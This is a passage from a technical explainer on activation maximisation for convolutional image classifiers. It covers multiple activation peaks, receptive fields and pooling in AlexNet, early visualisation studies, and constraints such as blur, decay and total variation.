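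A larger image can also hold several preferred patterns at once. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) includes a test on Inception-V3, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Enlarging the computed image by a factor of 3.5 and running five times as many steps produced pictures with patterns at several angles and scales. The thesis attributes this to the larger size, although the number of steps changed too. Pictures from separate runs may then look more alike because each contains a mix of the preferred patterns.

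### How many peaks do networks have?

No one appears to have measured and published how the number of distinct peaks per unit in trained networks changes as image size or depth increases. Existing theory covers networks with random weights, limits on what any network could do, and the regions that classifiers assign to each class.

In *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, Di Lillo (2025) analysed untrained networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers. As in the 2009 experiments, the inputs all have the same norm and so lie on a sphere. Di Lillo studied the expected number of critical points, which are the points where the gradient is zero and include all the peaks.

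The result depends on what one layer does to two nearly identical inputs. Let c be the factor by which the layer multiplies the squared distance between them. If c is below 1, the inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and the expected number of peaks levels off as the network gets deeper. If c is exactly 1, the number grows in proportion to L^(d/2), where L is the number of layers and d is one less than the number of pixels. If c is above 1, it grows in proportion to

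c^(Ld/2)

With c = 1.1, for example, each additional layer eventually multiplies the expected number of peaks by about 900 for a 12 × 12 patch and by about 180 million for a 20 × 20 patch. These factors describe growth with depth at a given image size, not the ratio between the two patch sizes at a fixed depth, because the constants in front of the formula also depend on d. The formula also holds only for many layers, and the 2009 networks had three. Training may also make the landscape much smoother or rougher than random weights do.

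Di Lillo also ran simulations on an ordinary sphere, equivalent to images of three pixels, using 1,000 random networks with one hidden layer. Networks with the tanh non-linearity, a stretched and shifted sigmoid, had about 1.6 peaks on average. For networks with rectifiers, the count rose as the grid of test points became finer, from 3 peaks on the coarsest grid to 93 on the finest. The formulas do not cover rectifiers, and Di Lillo conjectures that rectifier networks may have infinitely many critical points. The 2009 networks used sigmoids, whereas AlexNet and most of the photograph classifiers that followed used rectifiers, so the earlier agreement between runs might not have held for these networks even at the same image size. However, many of the extra peaks could be tiny, and a search with a reasonable step size might skip them.

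Other theorems limit how many separate pieces the region on one side of an activation threshold can have. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this number can grow exponentially with the size of a rectifier network if depth is unlimited, but only polynomially if depth is fixed. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (2026) gives an upper limit that depends on input dimension and depth for networks with another family of non-linearities. Both results concern what networks can represent, and the regions in trained networks may have far fewer pieces.

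Experiments on photograph classifiers seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi and colleagues could always find a continuous path between two images that a network assigned to the same class, with the whole path staying within that class. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) adds evidence that each class's region also has no holes, at least at the resolution tested, meaning that any loop of images within a class could be filled in with more images of that class.

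But a class region contains every image for which that class scores higher than the others, even narrowly. It can be connected and still contain many peaks, just as an island can have many mountains. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) is more relevant because it studies images with a low loss, which the network assigns to a class with high confidence. The loss generally rises and then falls along the straight line between two such images, but a further search finds a simple path around this barrier where the loss stays low. Two runs can therefore end at different images in the same high region, as with the circle of gratings. However, these paths connect images that the network classifies confidently, so they provide little evidence about units in the middle of the network.

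Wang and Ponce did study such units. They used a version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, that had been trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. A second network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into natural-looking images, and they searched for images by changing those numbers instead of the pixels. For 60 units in each of six layers, they computed each unit's preferred stimulus, then looked for images that produced a given activation but looked as different as possible from that stimulus. Some of these searches began at the preferred stimulus and others at random images.

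If all the images with a given activation formed one connected set, both kinds of search should get equally far from the preferred stimulus. The searches from random images got further in every layer. They went about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far on average in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in the higher layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that the units generally had several separate peaks. They described the peaks of middle-layer units as better connected, by "mountain ridges", and those of higher-layer units as more isolated. Of the two models above, middle-layer units are more like the one that ignores phase, and higher-layer units are more like the one that responds to any of several patterns.

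The evidence is indirect. It depends on a search from the preferred stimulus being able to reach every image in the same connected set, because a search that got stuck would produce the same ratios. Wang and Ponce also did not count the peaks or vary the size of the input images.

Another of their experiments shows how easily other peaks can be missed. They mapped the activations of 38,012 units across two-dimensional slices of the landscape, and deeper units were more likely to show a single, rounded peak. But each slice passed through a preferred stimulus they had already found, so it mostly showed the area around that peak. A unit can have many peaks far apart, each with a simple landscape around it.

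### Peaks and typical images

Large images bring another problem, even for units with only one peak. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou and colleagues argue that the peak of a high-dimensional distribution is usually very unlike the samples drawn from it. Their example is the standard Gaussian, in which each of n pixels is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable image has every pixel at 0, so its norm is 0. But the expected squared norm of a sample is the sum of the n variances, which is n, so samples have a norm close to √n. That is 12 for a patch of 12 × 12 pixels, 20 for 20 × 20, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

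Images near the peak are individually more probable than those further out, but there are far fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing a sample with a norm below √n/2 is at most exp(−9n/64). This is less than two in a billion for a 12 × 12 patch and less than one in 10²⁴ for a 20 × 20 patch.

The argument applies to activation maximisation because many later versions maximise h(x) − λR(x), where R(x) penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting image is also the peak of the distribution proportional to exp(h(x) − λR(x)). Even if the penalty describes natural images quite well, this image could be unlike almost everything that the distribution would produce. Zhou and colleagues show that small search errors don't fix this in the Gaussian case, where the result has to be off by a distance comparable to √n to reach the region where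 the samples lie. They therefore draw samples instead of searching for the peak.

The Gaussian has one peak for any n, so this effect cannot explain why runs disagreed at 20 × 20. Erhan and colleagues also avoided the simplest form of the effect by fixing the norm at the dataset's average, which kept the search away from blank images.

Their preferred stimuli were still far from typical. In fully whitened patches of n pixels, the dot product of a patch with any filter of norm 1 has a standard deviation of 1, and the average patch norm is about √n. A first-layer unit's preferred stimulus has this norm and is perfectly aligned with the unit's filter, so their dot product is about 12 standard deviations above the mean for 12 × 12 patches and about 20 for 20 × 20. Real patches produce strong responses more often than Gaussian data would, but hardly any produce responses close to these.

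An atypical image can still be informative. For example, a first-layer filter describes its unit completely, because the unit's response to any image follows from a weighted sum of the pixels, with the filter's values as the weights. But for a deeper unit, the features that produce an extreme activation may not be the ones that matter at the much lower activations photographs usually produce.

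## What local connections, weight sharing and pooling change

Erhan and colleagues hoped that convolutional networks would make good visualisations possible again. Unlike the fully connected networks of 2009, these have local connections, shared weights and pooling layers. Each of these features affects activation maximisation differently, and pooling probably worsens the problem of multiple local maxima.

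### Local connections

If a unit in a large convolutional network had a receptive field of only 12 × 12 pixels, the patch size Erhan and colleagues used successfully in 2009, finding its preferred stimulus would be no bigger a problem than the ones they solved, however large the photograph.

The width of a unit's receptive field follows from the sizes of the layers below it. Let k_l be the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l, and let the layer's stride be the number of steps that the filter moves between one unit and the next. The width r_l of the receptive field is then

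r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

starting from r_0 = 1, because a pixel covers only itself. The product of the strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. A filter that spans k_l of those units covers the receptive field of the first one, plus k_l − 1 further steps of that distance.

AlexNet's first layer has filters of 11 × 11 pixels and a stride of 4, so its receptive fields are 11 pixels wide and its units are 4 pixels apart. A pooling layer with 3 × 3 blocks follows, which gives 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. It has a stride of 2, so its units are 8 pixels apart. The second convolutional layer has 5 × 5 filters, which gives 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The remaining layers work the same way:

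| Layer | Filter or block | Stride | Distance between neighbouring units (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |

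The formula also reproduces the receptive fields reported in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009). The convolutional network tested there has 10 × 10 filters and 2 × 2 pooling in both layers, and its receptive fields are 11 and 31 pixels wide after the first and second pooling steps.

Only the first of AlexNet's five convolutional layers has receptive fields smaller than the 12 × 12 patches that worked in 2009. The second layer's are already much larger than the 20 × 20 patches that failed. The first layer didn't need small receptive fields, because the activation of a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels has a single peak at any image size. Fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones, so the units that represent classes such as "bell pepper" have the whole photograph as their receptive field. Local connections alone therefore cannot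 explain why activation maximisation later gave useful pictures of deeper units.

This is an inference from the layer sizes, not an experimental result, and other differences between the networks limit it. AlexNet uses rectifiers instead of sigmoids and learned from more than a million labelled colour photographs, whereas the 2009 patch networks learned from 100,000 whitened grey patches without labels. The size at which the search broke down for one kind of network may therefore not apply to the other. Luo and colleagues also showed that pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence, so a second-layer unit depends mostly on an area narrower than its 51-pixel field. But that area would have to be less than two fifths as wide as the field to fit within 20 pixels.

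Other convolutional networks have small receptive fields in more of their layers. With 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and no pooling, each layer widens the receptive field by only 2 pixels, so it is 11 pixels wide in the fifth layer and 21 in the tenth. The lower layers of such a network would allow a fairer test of local connections, because their units are non-linear and still have small receptive fields.

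The Stanford web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* comes close to this case. It shows pooled units with 10 × 10 pixel receptive fields, from a network trained on small grey photographs. The preferred stimulus of the first unit shown is a clean Gabor filter, a short grating that fades towards its edges. However, the page shows only one preferred stimulus per unit and does not compare runs from different starting points.

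### Weight sharing

Weight sharing reduces the number of pictures a researcher needs to compute. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 43,264 units, arranged in 256 channels of 13 × 13. The units in a channel differ only in position, so shifting one unit's preferred stimulus 16 pixels to the right gives a preferred stimulus for the next unit on the right. Therefore, 256 pictures, one per channel, are enough to cover the whole layer.

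Units in the same channel have exactly the same preferred stimulus, apart from its position, only when their receptive fields lie entirely inside the image. AlexNet pads the input to each of its later convolutional layers with a border of zeros, and many units' receptive fields extend into this border. Fifth-layer receptive fields are 163 pixels wide and the images are 227 pixels wide, so only 25 of the 169 units in each fifth-layer channel avoid the border completely. The others respond to a pattern that is partly cut off, so their preferred stimuli may differ somewhat from those of the central units.

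Sharing weights does not change how many peaks a single unit has. If the function a channel applies has ten peaks, so does every unit in the channel.

Weight sharing makes it easier to train a network on large images because each photograph provides many examples for every filter. This could matter if poor training contributed to the failure at 20 × 20. AlexNet applies its first-layer filters at 55 × 55 positions, so 33 photographs give a filter about as many patches to learn from as the 100,000 in the 2009 dataset. These patches overlap, so they are less varied than 100,000 separate patches, but AlexNet's training set contains over a million photographs.

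Weight sharing and pooling also save computing time. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues report that, for images of 200 × 200 pixels, their three-layer network would have run more than 100 times slower without weight sharing and about 10 times slower without pooling.

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of weight sharing in networks with random, untrained weights. They compared networks that applied the same filters at every position with otherwise identical networks that used different filters at each position. When a simple classifier used the networks' outputs to recognise objects, sharing improved accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on one dataset and 1.5 on another. They compared only classification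 accuracy, so the study did not test the 2009 hope. One could test it by training both versions and checking whether runs from different starts agree more often when the weights are shared.

### Pooling

A unit in AlexNet's first pooling layer outputs the largest of nine activations from a 3 × 3 block of units, which apply the same 11 × 11 filter at positions 4 pixels apart. The pooling unit therefore has nine equally good preferred stimuli, one for each filter position, even though its receptive field is only 19 pixels wide.

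The number can grow quickly in the next layer. The receptive fields of four of these pooled units fit inside a second-layer unit's receptive field without overlapping. If the second-layer unit adds their outputs with equal positive weights, each of the four patterns can be at any of its nine positions without changing the total, so the unit has 9⁴ = 6,561 equally good preferred stimuli. Second-layer units in AlexNet combine many overlapping pooled units, and the network rescales activations between layers, so the actual number could be quite different.

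All 6,561 images would look similar to a person, since they contain the same four patterns in nearly the same arrangement. A pixel-by-pixel comparison might still show large differences, because moving a fine grating by a few pixels can turn light stripes into dark ones. So whether pooling makes runs disagree depends on how one compares them. Erhan and colleagues compared their results by eye and counted runs as agreeing if they produced "roughly the same" pattern. By that standard, runs for a pooled unit that differed only by small shifts could still agree.

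Some networks pool by adding up squared activations instead of taking the largest. Saxe and colleagues worked out the preferred stimuli for this case. Their unit slides a filter f across an image x of n × n pixels and computes

p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)²

where f ∗ x is the grid of responses and the sum runs over all positions. They first assume that the filter wraps around at the edges of the image. The image of norm 1 that gives the highest activation is then a grating,

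x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πvm/n + 2πhs/n + φ)

where m and s are the row and column of a pixel, and v and h are the vertical and horizontal frequencies at which the filter responds most strongly. To see why, think of the image as a sum of gratings with different frequencies. The filter multiplies each grating by a fixed factor, and the unit adds up the squares of the results. Since the norm limits the total strength of the gratings, the best choice is to put all of it into the frequency with the largest factor.

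The phase φ can take any value, so the preferred stimuli form the same kind of circle as those of the complex-cell model.

In most networks, the filter stops at the edge of the image instead of wrapping around. Saxe and colleagues prove that a grating still comes within K/n of the highest possible activation, where K = 4k³‖f‖² for a k × k filter f and an n × n image. This bound is useful only when the image is much larger than the filter. Their examples have 6 × 6 filters and 20 × 20 images, so K/n is about 43‖f‖². The activation can never exceed 36‖f‖² with a filter of that size, so the bound guarantees nothing in these examples.

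The result holds for any filter, even a random one, as long as its strongest frequency is not zero. A clean grating may therefore come from the architecture, so it is not evidence that the unit learned anything. On the Stanford page, some units with random weights also have grating-like preferred stimuli, and one could easily mistake them for trained units by looking only at those stimuli. However, the changes these random units tolerate are messy, while most of the trained units tolerate clear shifts, rotations or changes of size.

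Goodfellow and colleagues measured how invariant the units in different networks are. For each unit, they set an activation threshold that about 1% of random inputs exceed. They then took inputs that activated the unit almost as strongly as possible, transformed them, and measured the share that still exceeded the threshold. The invariance score is this share divided by the share for random inputs. A score of 1 means the transformed inputs exceed the threshold no more often than random ones, and a score near 100 means almost all of them exceed it.

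In a convolutional deep belief network with two layers, the scores rose from the first layer to the second in every test:

| Change to the input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted stripes of a grating | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated grating | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Movement in natural videos | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Change of viewing angle in natural videos | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The test with shifted stripes covered every phase, so a score of 95 means that second-layer units responded to their best grating at almost any phase. The strength of the response may still have varied with phase, because an activation can be above the threshold but well below its maximum.

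Goodfellow and colleagues also tested stacked auto-encoders, which are similar to one of the two kinds of network in the 2009 experiments, on patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Adding layers improved invariance modestly, but the improvement was statistically very clear when they retrained the best network of each depth 100 times. The deeper auto-encoders tolerated rotation better but tolerated shifts slightly less well.

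Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the two kinds of network can't be compared directly by score because their receptive fields have different sizes. Size also complicates the increase within the convolutional network. Its second-layer units cover 31 pixels instead of 11, so some of the extra invariance may come from their size or depth and not from pooling. Still, the results fit the argument that pooling adds invariance. More invariance generally means more preferred stimuli, so if runs from different starting points agree more often in convolutional networks, pooling is unlikely to be the reason.

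### The first pictures from large images

Several groups soon published visualisations of units in networks that took much larger images. Lee and colleagues, and Zeiler and Fergus, used methods that involve no search. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used activation maximisation. None of the four groups reported whether runs from different starting points gave similar results.

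| Work | Image size (pixels) | Shared weights | Source of the pictures | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | up to 200 × 200 | yes | weighted sums of filters | none, as there is no search |
| Le and colleagues | 200 × 200 | no | activation maximisation with a fixed norm | no comparison reported |
| Zeiler and Fergus | 224 × 224 | yes | activations from photographs, projected back to pixels | none, as there is no search |
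| Simonyan and colleagues | similar to AlexNet | yes, except in the top layers | activation maximisation with a penalty on the norm | always a blank image |

Lee and colleagues built a deep belief network out of convolutional Boltzmann machines, with a form of pooling that also works in reverse so that the network can generate images. They trained its upper layers on up to 100 unlabelled images from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs, and visualised each unit as a weighted sum of filters. Many second-layer units showed parts of objects, and the third layer combined these into larger structures. By the formula above, a third-layer unit has a receptive field of 120 × 120 pixels, 36 times the area of the patches used in the failed 2009 attempt.

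They also measured, independently of the pictures, how well individual units could tell faces from cars and motorbikes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score for faces was 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The pictures of faces and face parts thus came from units that responded selectively to faces.

These results show that units with large receptive fields can still produce recognisable pictures. But Le and colleagues point out that the training images were aligned and came from one selected category. If variety in the training images caused the 2009 failure, as Erhan and colleagues suspected, a set of similar faces should be an easy case despite its size. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of four categories, and its third-layer units still tended to be specific to one kind of object. Their network for varied natural scenes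 had only two layers, and many of its second-layer units responded to contours, corners and angles.

A weighted sum would also have given a single picture for a unit on which activation maximisation gave a different result every time.

Activation maximisation produced an image of a face from a nine-layer auto-encoder that Le and colleagues had trained, without labels, on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The first-layer filters covered 18 × 18 pixels, and the pooling layers computed the square root of a sum of squares. Unlike a convolutional network, the auto-encoder had separate weights at every position, about a billion in total. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

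"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tested every unit in its network as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of which were faces. The best unit separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters and 64.8% for calling every image a non-face. Computing the fixed-norm input that most activated this unit, as in the 2009 work, produced a recognisable face. The same method produced a cat's face and a human body for two other units.

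Of the four works, the one by Le and colleagues is closest to the 2009 experiments, because its search constrained only the norm. It shows that a recognisable preferred stimulus is possible for images of 200 × 200 pixels, even without shared weights. When Nguyen and colleagues searched without added constraints for the preferred stimulus of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, they got only noise. Le and colleagues used whitened images, rescaled the activations within each neighbourhood and trained without labels. Any of these differences might explain their clearer result, but they did not test which.

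The three published pictures are weak evidence about units in general. Le and colleagues selected these units because they were the best at detecting faces, cats and bodies, so other units may have given much less recognisable pictures. They also acknowledged that the search used to produce the pictures could get stuck at a local optimum. The face unit's response was robust to shifts, changes of size and rotation of the head, so it probably had many preferred stimuli. Starting the search elsewhere might have led to faces at other positions or angles.

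The separate test also gives a rough idea of how accurate the picture is. Someone who concluded from the face that the unit detects faces would have been broadly right, but the unit misclassified 18% of the test images. The error rate on new images would probably be higher, because Le and colleagues used the same test images to choose the unit and its threshold.

Zeiler and Fergus used a network similar to AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. For each channel, they found the nine strongest activations across a separate set of photographs. For each of these activations, they set all others in the layer to zero and worked backwards to the pixels. At each pooling layer, they returned the value to the position that had held the maximum in the original photograph. At each rectifier, they removed negative values, and at each convolutional layer, they applied the same filters in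 reverse.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that Zeiler and Fergus's procedure is almost the same as computing the gradient of the activation at the photograph. The two methods treat convolution and pooling identically and differ only at the rectifiers. If a rectifier's input was positive for the photograph and a value of −3 comes back to it, the gradient method passes on the −3, while theirs passes on 0. If the input was negative and a value of 4 comes back, the gradient method passes on 0, while theirs passes on the 4. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures are therefore close to a single step of activation maximisation that starts from a photograph.

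The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses. In one fifth-layer channel, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked some pictures by covering parts of a photograph with a grey square. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the picture. The pictures also revealed artefacts in AlexNet's second layer, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the large stride in the first layer. Reducing that stride from 4 to 2 and the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels removed the artefacts and improved classification.

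Using nine photographs avoids assuming that each channel has only one preferred stimulus, and the differences between the projections give some idea of the channel's invariances. But each projection resembles part of its photograph because it reuses the positions recorded at the pooling layers. The method thus shows which parts of existing images matter and does not search for an image that would activate the channel more strongly.

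**Class images with a penalty.** Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to the output units of a network with five convolutional layers, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of fixing the norm, they looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An image that maximises this expression also has the highest score of all images with the same norm, since they all have the same penalty. The solution therefore also solves the 2009 problem for some value of ρ, but ρ now depends on the unit. For a score w·I, the best image is w/(2λ). With weights of 3 and 4 and λ = 0.25, its pixel values are 6 and 8, as in the earlier example with ρ = 10. Doubling the weights would double the norm of the image as well.

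Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score itself, not the probability that the network calculates from it. The probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises this to 99%, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear.

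The class images were understandable, and each combined several aspects of the class's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues describe a typical weakness of such images, in which many pieces of bell pepper are scattered across the picture instead of forming one whole pepper. They suggest that changing individual pixels makes it easy to add local details but hard to produce a coherent object.

When the total norm is fixed, repeating a pattern raises a class unit's score if the unit adds up evidence across positions, but lowers it if the unit takes only the strongest evidence from any one position. Suppose a single copy with norm ρ gives a score of ρ. Four separate copies with the same total norm each have half the contrast, so each contributes ρ/2. Adding them gives 2ρ, while taking only the strongest gives ρ/2. Repeated objects in a visualisation therefore suggest that the network adds up evidence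 across positions, but they do not show that the unit gives higher scores to photographs with several peppers than to photographs with one.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced further constraints to get clearer pictures than these early searches had produced.

Simonyan and colleagues began every search from a blank image, so their results cannot show whether different starts for the same class lead to different images. Nguyen and colleagues say that different random starts often lead to similar results, but they cite only two works for this. One is the 2009 report, which tested no convolutional networks, so for those networks their claim rests only on the other, a later study of units that respond to several distinct kinds of image.

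## Hand-written constraints that keep the search near natural images

In a large convolutional network, activation maximisation usually reaches a high activation easily, but the resulting image tends to look like noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, most notable papers on the subject propose a way to deal with this. The simplest remedies are constraints that a researcher can write as a short rule, without training a second model on photographs.

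### Confident classifications of noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated Simonyan and colleagues' search on a version of AlexNet, with small changes. They started from the average training image plus very faint noise and followed the gradient of a class's probability. The search quickly reached a probability of 99.99% for the classes they show, and most of the images were unrecognisable. By comparison, the network's median confidence for photographs it classifies correctly is 86.7%.

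Maximising the probability instead of the class score may have made these images worse, since Simonyan and colleagues had found that it gives less clear pictures. But the problem arises even without gradients. The team that made these images also used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps changes that raise the probability of some class. One version changed individual pixels, and the other changed a small pattern-generating network, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive images.

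| Network | What the algorithm changed | Rounds | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits, 28 × 28) | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits, 28 × 28) | pattern generator | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs, 256 × 256) | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs, 256 × 256) | pattern generator | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit results show that even small noise-like images can get high scores. These images were the same size as the digits in the 2009 experiments, where some preferred stimuli looked like distorted digits. LeNet is convolutional, so convolution doesn't prevent the problem.

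However, the two experiments differ in more than convolution. LeNet had learned from labels and used rectifiers. The evolutionary search looked for any image with a high probability, whereas Erhan and colleagues looked for the highest activation at a fixed norm. If the other nine digits have equal scores, a digit only has to score about 11.4 higher to reach a probability of 99.99%. Many images could do this, so the evolutionary search doesn't show that the highest-scoring image for a digit is noise.

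The algorithm reached lower confidence on AlexNet, where it had to adjust 196,608 numbers instead of 784. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on the same network, so the algorithm's lower result does not mean that larger images are safer.

With a mild penalty on large pixel values, different samples of the faint starting noise still led to visibly different images for the same class. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to different local optima. Large convolutional networks therefore had both this problem and noisy output images, though the noisy output attracted more attention.

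Some of the unrecognisable images were informative. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. The team also gave patterned images made for one network to a second network, trained in the same way from different initial weights. The second network chose the same class for 64% of them, which is far above chance with 1,000 classes, so many of the patterns reflected something that both networks had learned.

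### Where the noise comes from

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn only to tell classes apart, not what images of each class look like. The region of image space that a network assigns to a class can then be much larger than the part that contains photographs. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) similarly describes such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used in training. This explains why unnatural images can score highly, but not why the search produces fine-grained noise in particular.

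*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, by Yosinski and colleagues, tentatively explains why the search favours fine detail. Coarse patterns have more contrast than fine ones in photographs, so the first-layer filters that detect coarse patterns have higher activations. The average was 90 for the five coarsest edge filters and 5.4 for the five finest, a ratio of about 17. A second-layer unit therefore needs larger weights for the fine filters if it is to use both. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so adding fine detail is the quickest way to raise the unit's activation.

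Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, also attribute the noise to pooling and strides larger than 1. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, the filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies under either two or three filter positions in each direction. It therefore affects four to nine units per channel, and the number varies in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. The gradient adds up the contributions of these units, so it can contain a grid unrelated to what the visualised unit detects. The fully connected networks of 2009 had no strides or pooling, so convolutional architectures may have introduced this cause of noise.

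Image size can also make the noise worse. Suppose a unit computes w·x, and one changes each of the n pixel values by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the activation. The activation rises by

ε Σ |wᵢ| ≈ ε √n ‖w‖

if the weights are of similar size. For the same ε and ‖w‖, the rise is 14 times as large for CaffeNet's 154,587 pixel values as for a digit's 784. Faint noise thus becomes more effective as images grow, provided that training does not reduce the weights to compensate. Deeper units are not linear, but they can behave almost linearly over small changes.

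### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues alternated gradient steps with operations that make the image slightly more natural:

x ← r(x + η ∂h/∂x)

where η is the step size and r is one or more of four operations. Pixel values here are measured relative to the average training image, so a value of zero is not black.

| Operation | Effect on the image | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | multiplies every value by 1 − θ | extreme values at a few pixels |
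| Gaussian blur | averages each pixel with its neighbours | fine noise |
| Clipping by norm | sets the faintest pixels to zero | weak patterns around the main object |
| Clipping by contribution | sets the pixels with the least influence on the activation to zero | details that hardly affect the unit |

Decay has much the same effect as the norm penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues. For the earlier two-pixel unit with weights 3 and 4, a step size of 1 and a decay of one third make the image settle at 6 and 8. The gradient step raises these values to 9 and 12, and multiplying by two thirds brings them back.

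Blur mainly weakens fine detail. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 95% of the contrast of a grating that repeats every 20 pixels, but only about 1% of the contrast of stripes one pixel wide. Blurring every few steps stops fine noise from building up, but it also weakens real edges.

Finding a pixel's contribution exactly would require setting the pixel to zero and running the network again, which takes 51,529 runs for an image of 227 × 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead approximated it by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value. This requires only one gradient calculation for the whole image.

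Each operation helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better. Too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. The team tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable images in different styles. The combination they used for most of their pictures relied mainly on blur, applied after every fourth step, with no clipping and almost no decay.

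Yosinski and colleagues say that one can guess a unit's class from sets of these images in nearly every case, but they judged this themselves from pictures they had selected and did not test it on other people. Their figure showing four runs per channel is also relevant to the 2009 question, because the patterns varied more between runs in higher layers, with a large jump from the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one. The constraints made the images more recognisable but did not make the runs agree.

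The constraints also lower the activation. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the average confidence was 98.6% with a decay of 1% per step. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, although some images became clearer.

### Total variation

Blur weakens sharp edges along with noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a penalty called total variation, which depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels. They were looking for an image that reproduces a whole layer's activations, but the penalty works equally well in activation maximisation. For a grey image it is

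R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

where x(i, j) is the value in row i and column j, and the sum covers all pixels. For colour images they added the penalties for the three colours.

The exponent β determines how the penalty treats edges. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1, the penalty with β = 1 is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or four equal steps. It therefore allows sharp edges and favours patches of uniform colour. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.25 for the four steps, so it favours gradual changes. Both values penalise noise heavily, giving a penalty of 19 for a row of 20 pixels that alternates between 0 and 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a β above 1, which gave up some sharpness to avoid artefacts where the changes were concentrated at isolated points or curves.

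Total variation became a standard constraint. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) combined it with random shifts of the image on an AlexNet-like network, and compared it with blur, norm penalties and other constraints.

### Random transformations and Fourier parametrisation

Another way to remove noise is to randomly shift, scale and rotate the image slightly before each gradient step, then calculate the gradient for the transformed version. Only patterns that raise the activation under most of the transformations can build up. Stripes one pixel wide, for example, swap light and dark when the image moves by a pixel, so the contributions from different steps tend to cancel.

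Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. For a single first-layer unit, the average activation over shifts this large is the response of a filter blurred beyond recognition. But they mostly visualised whole channels, in which a shifted pattern activates a neighbouring unit. Because of this weight sharing, the shifts do much less harm and mainly penalise patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's strides.

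Olah and colleagues also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of gratings, each with a magnitude (its contrast) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted a list z of Fourier coefficients, from which the image follows as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

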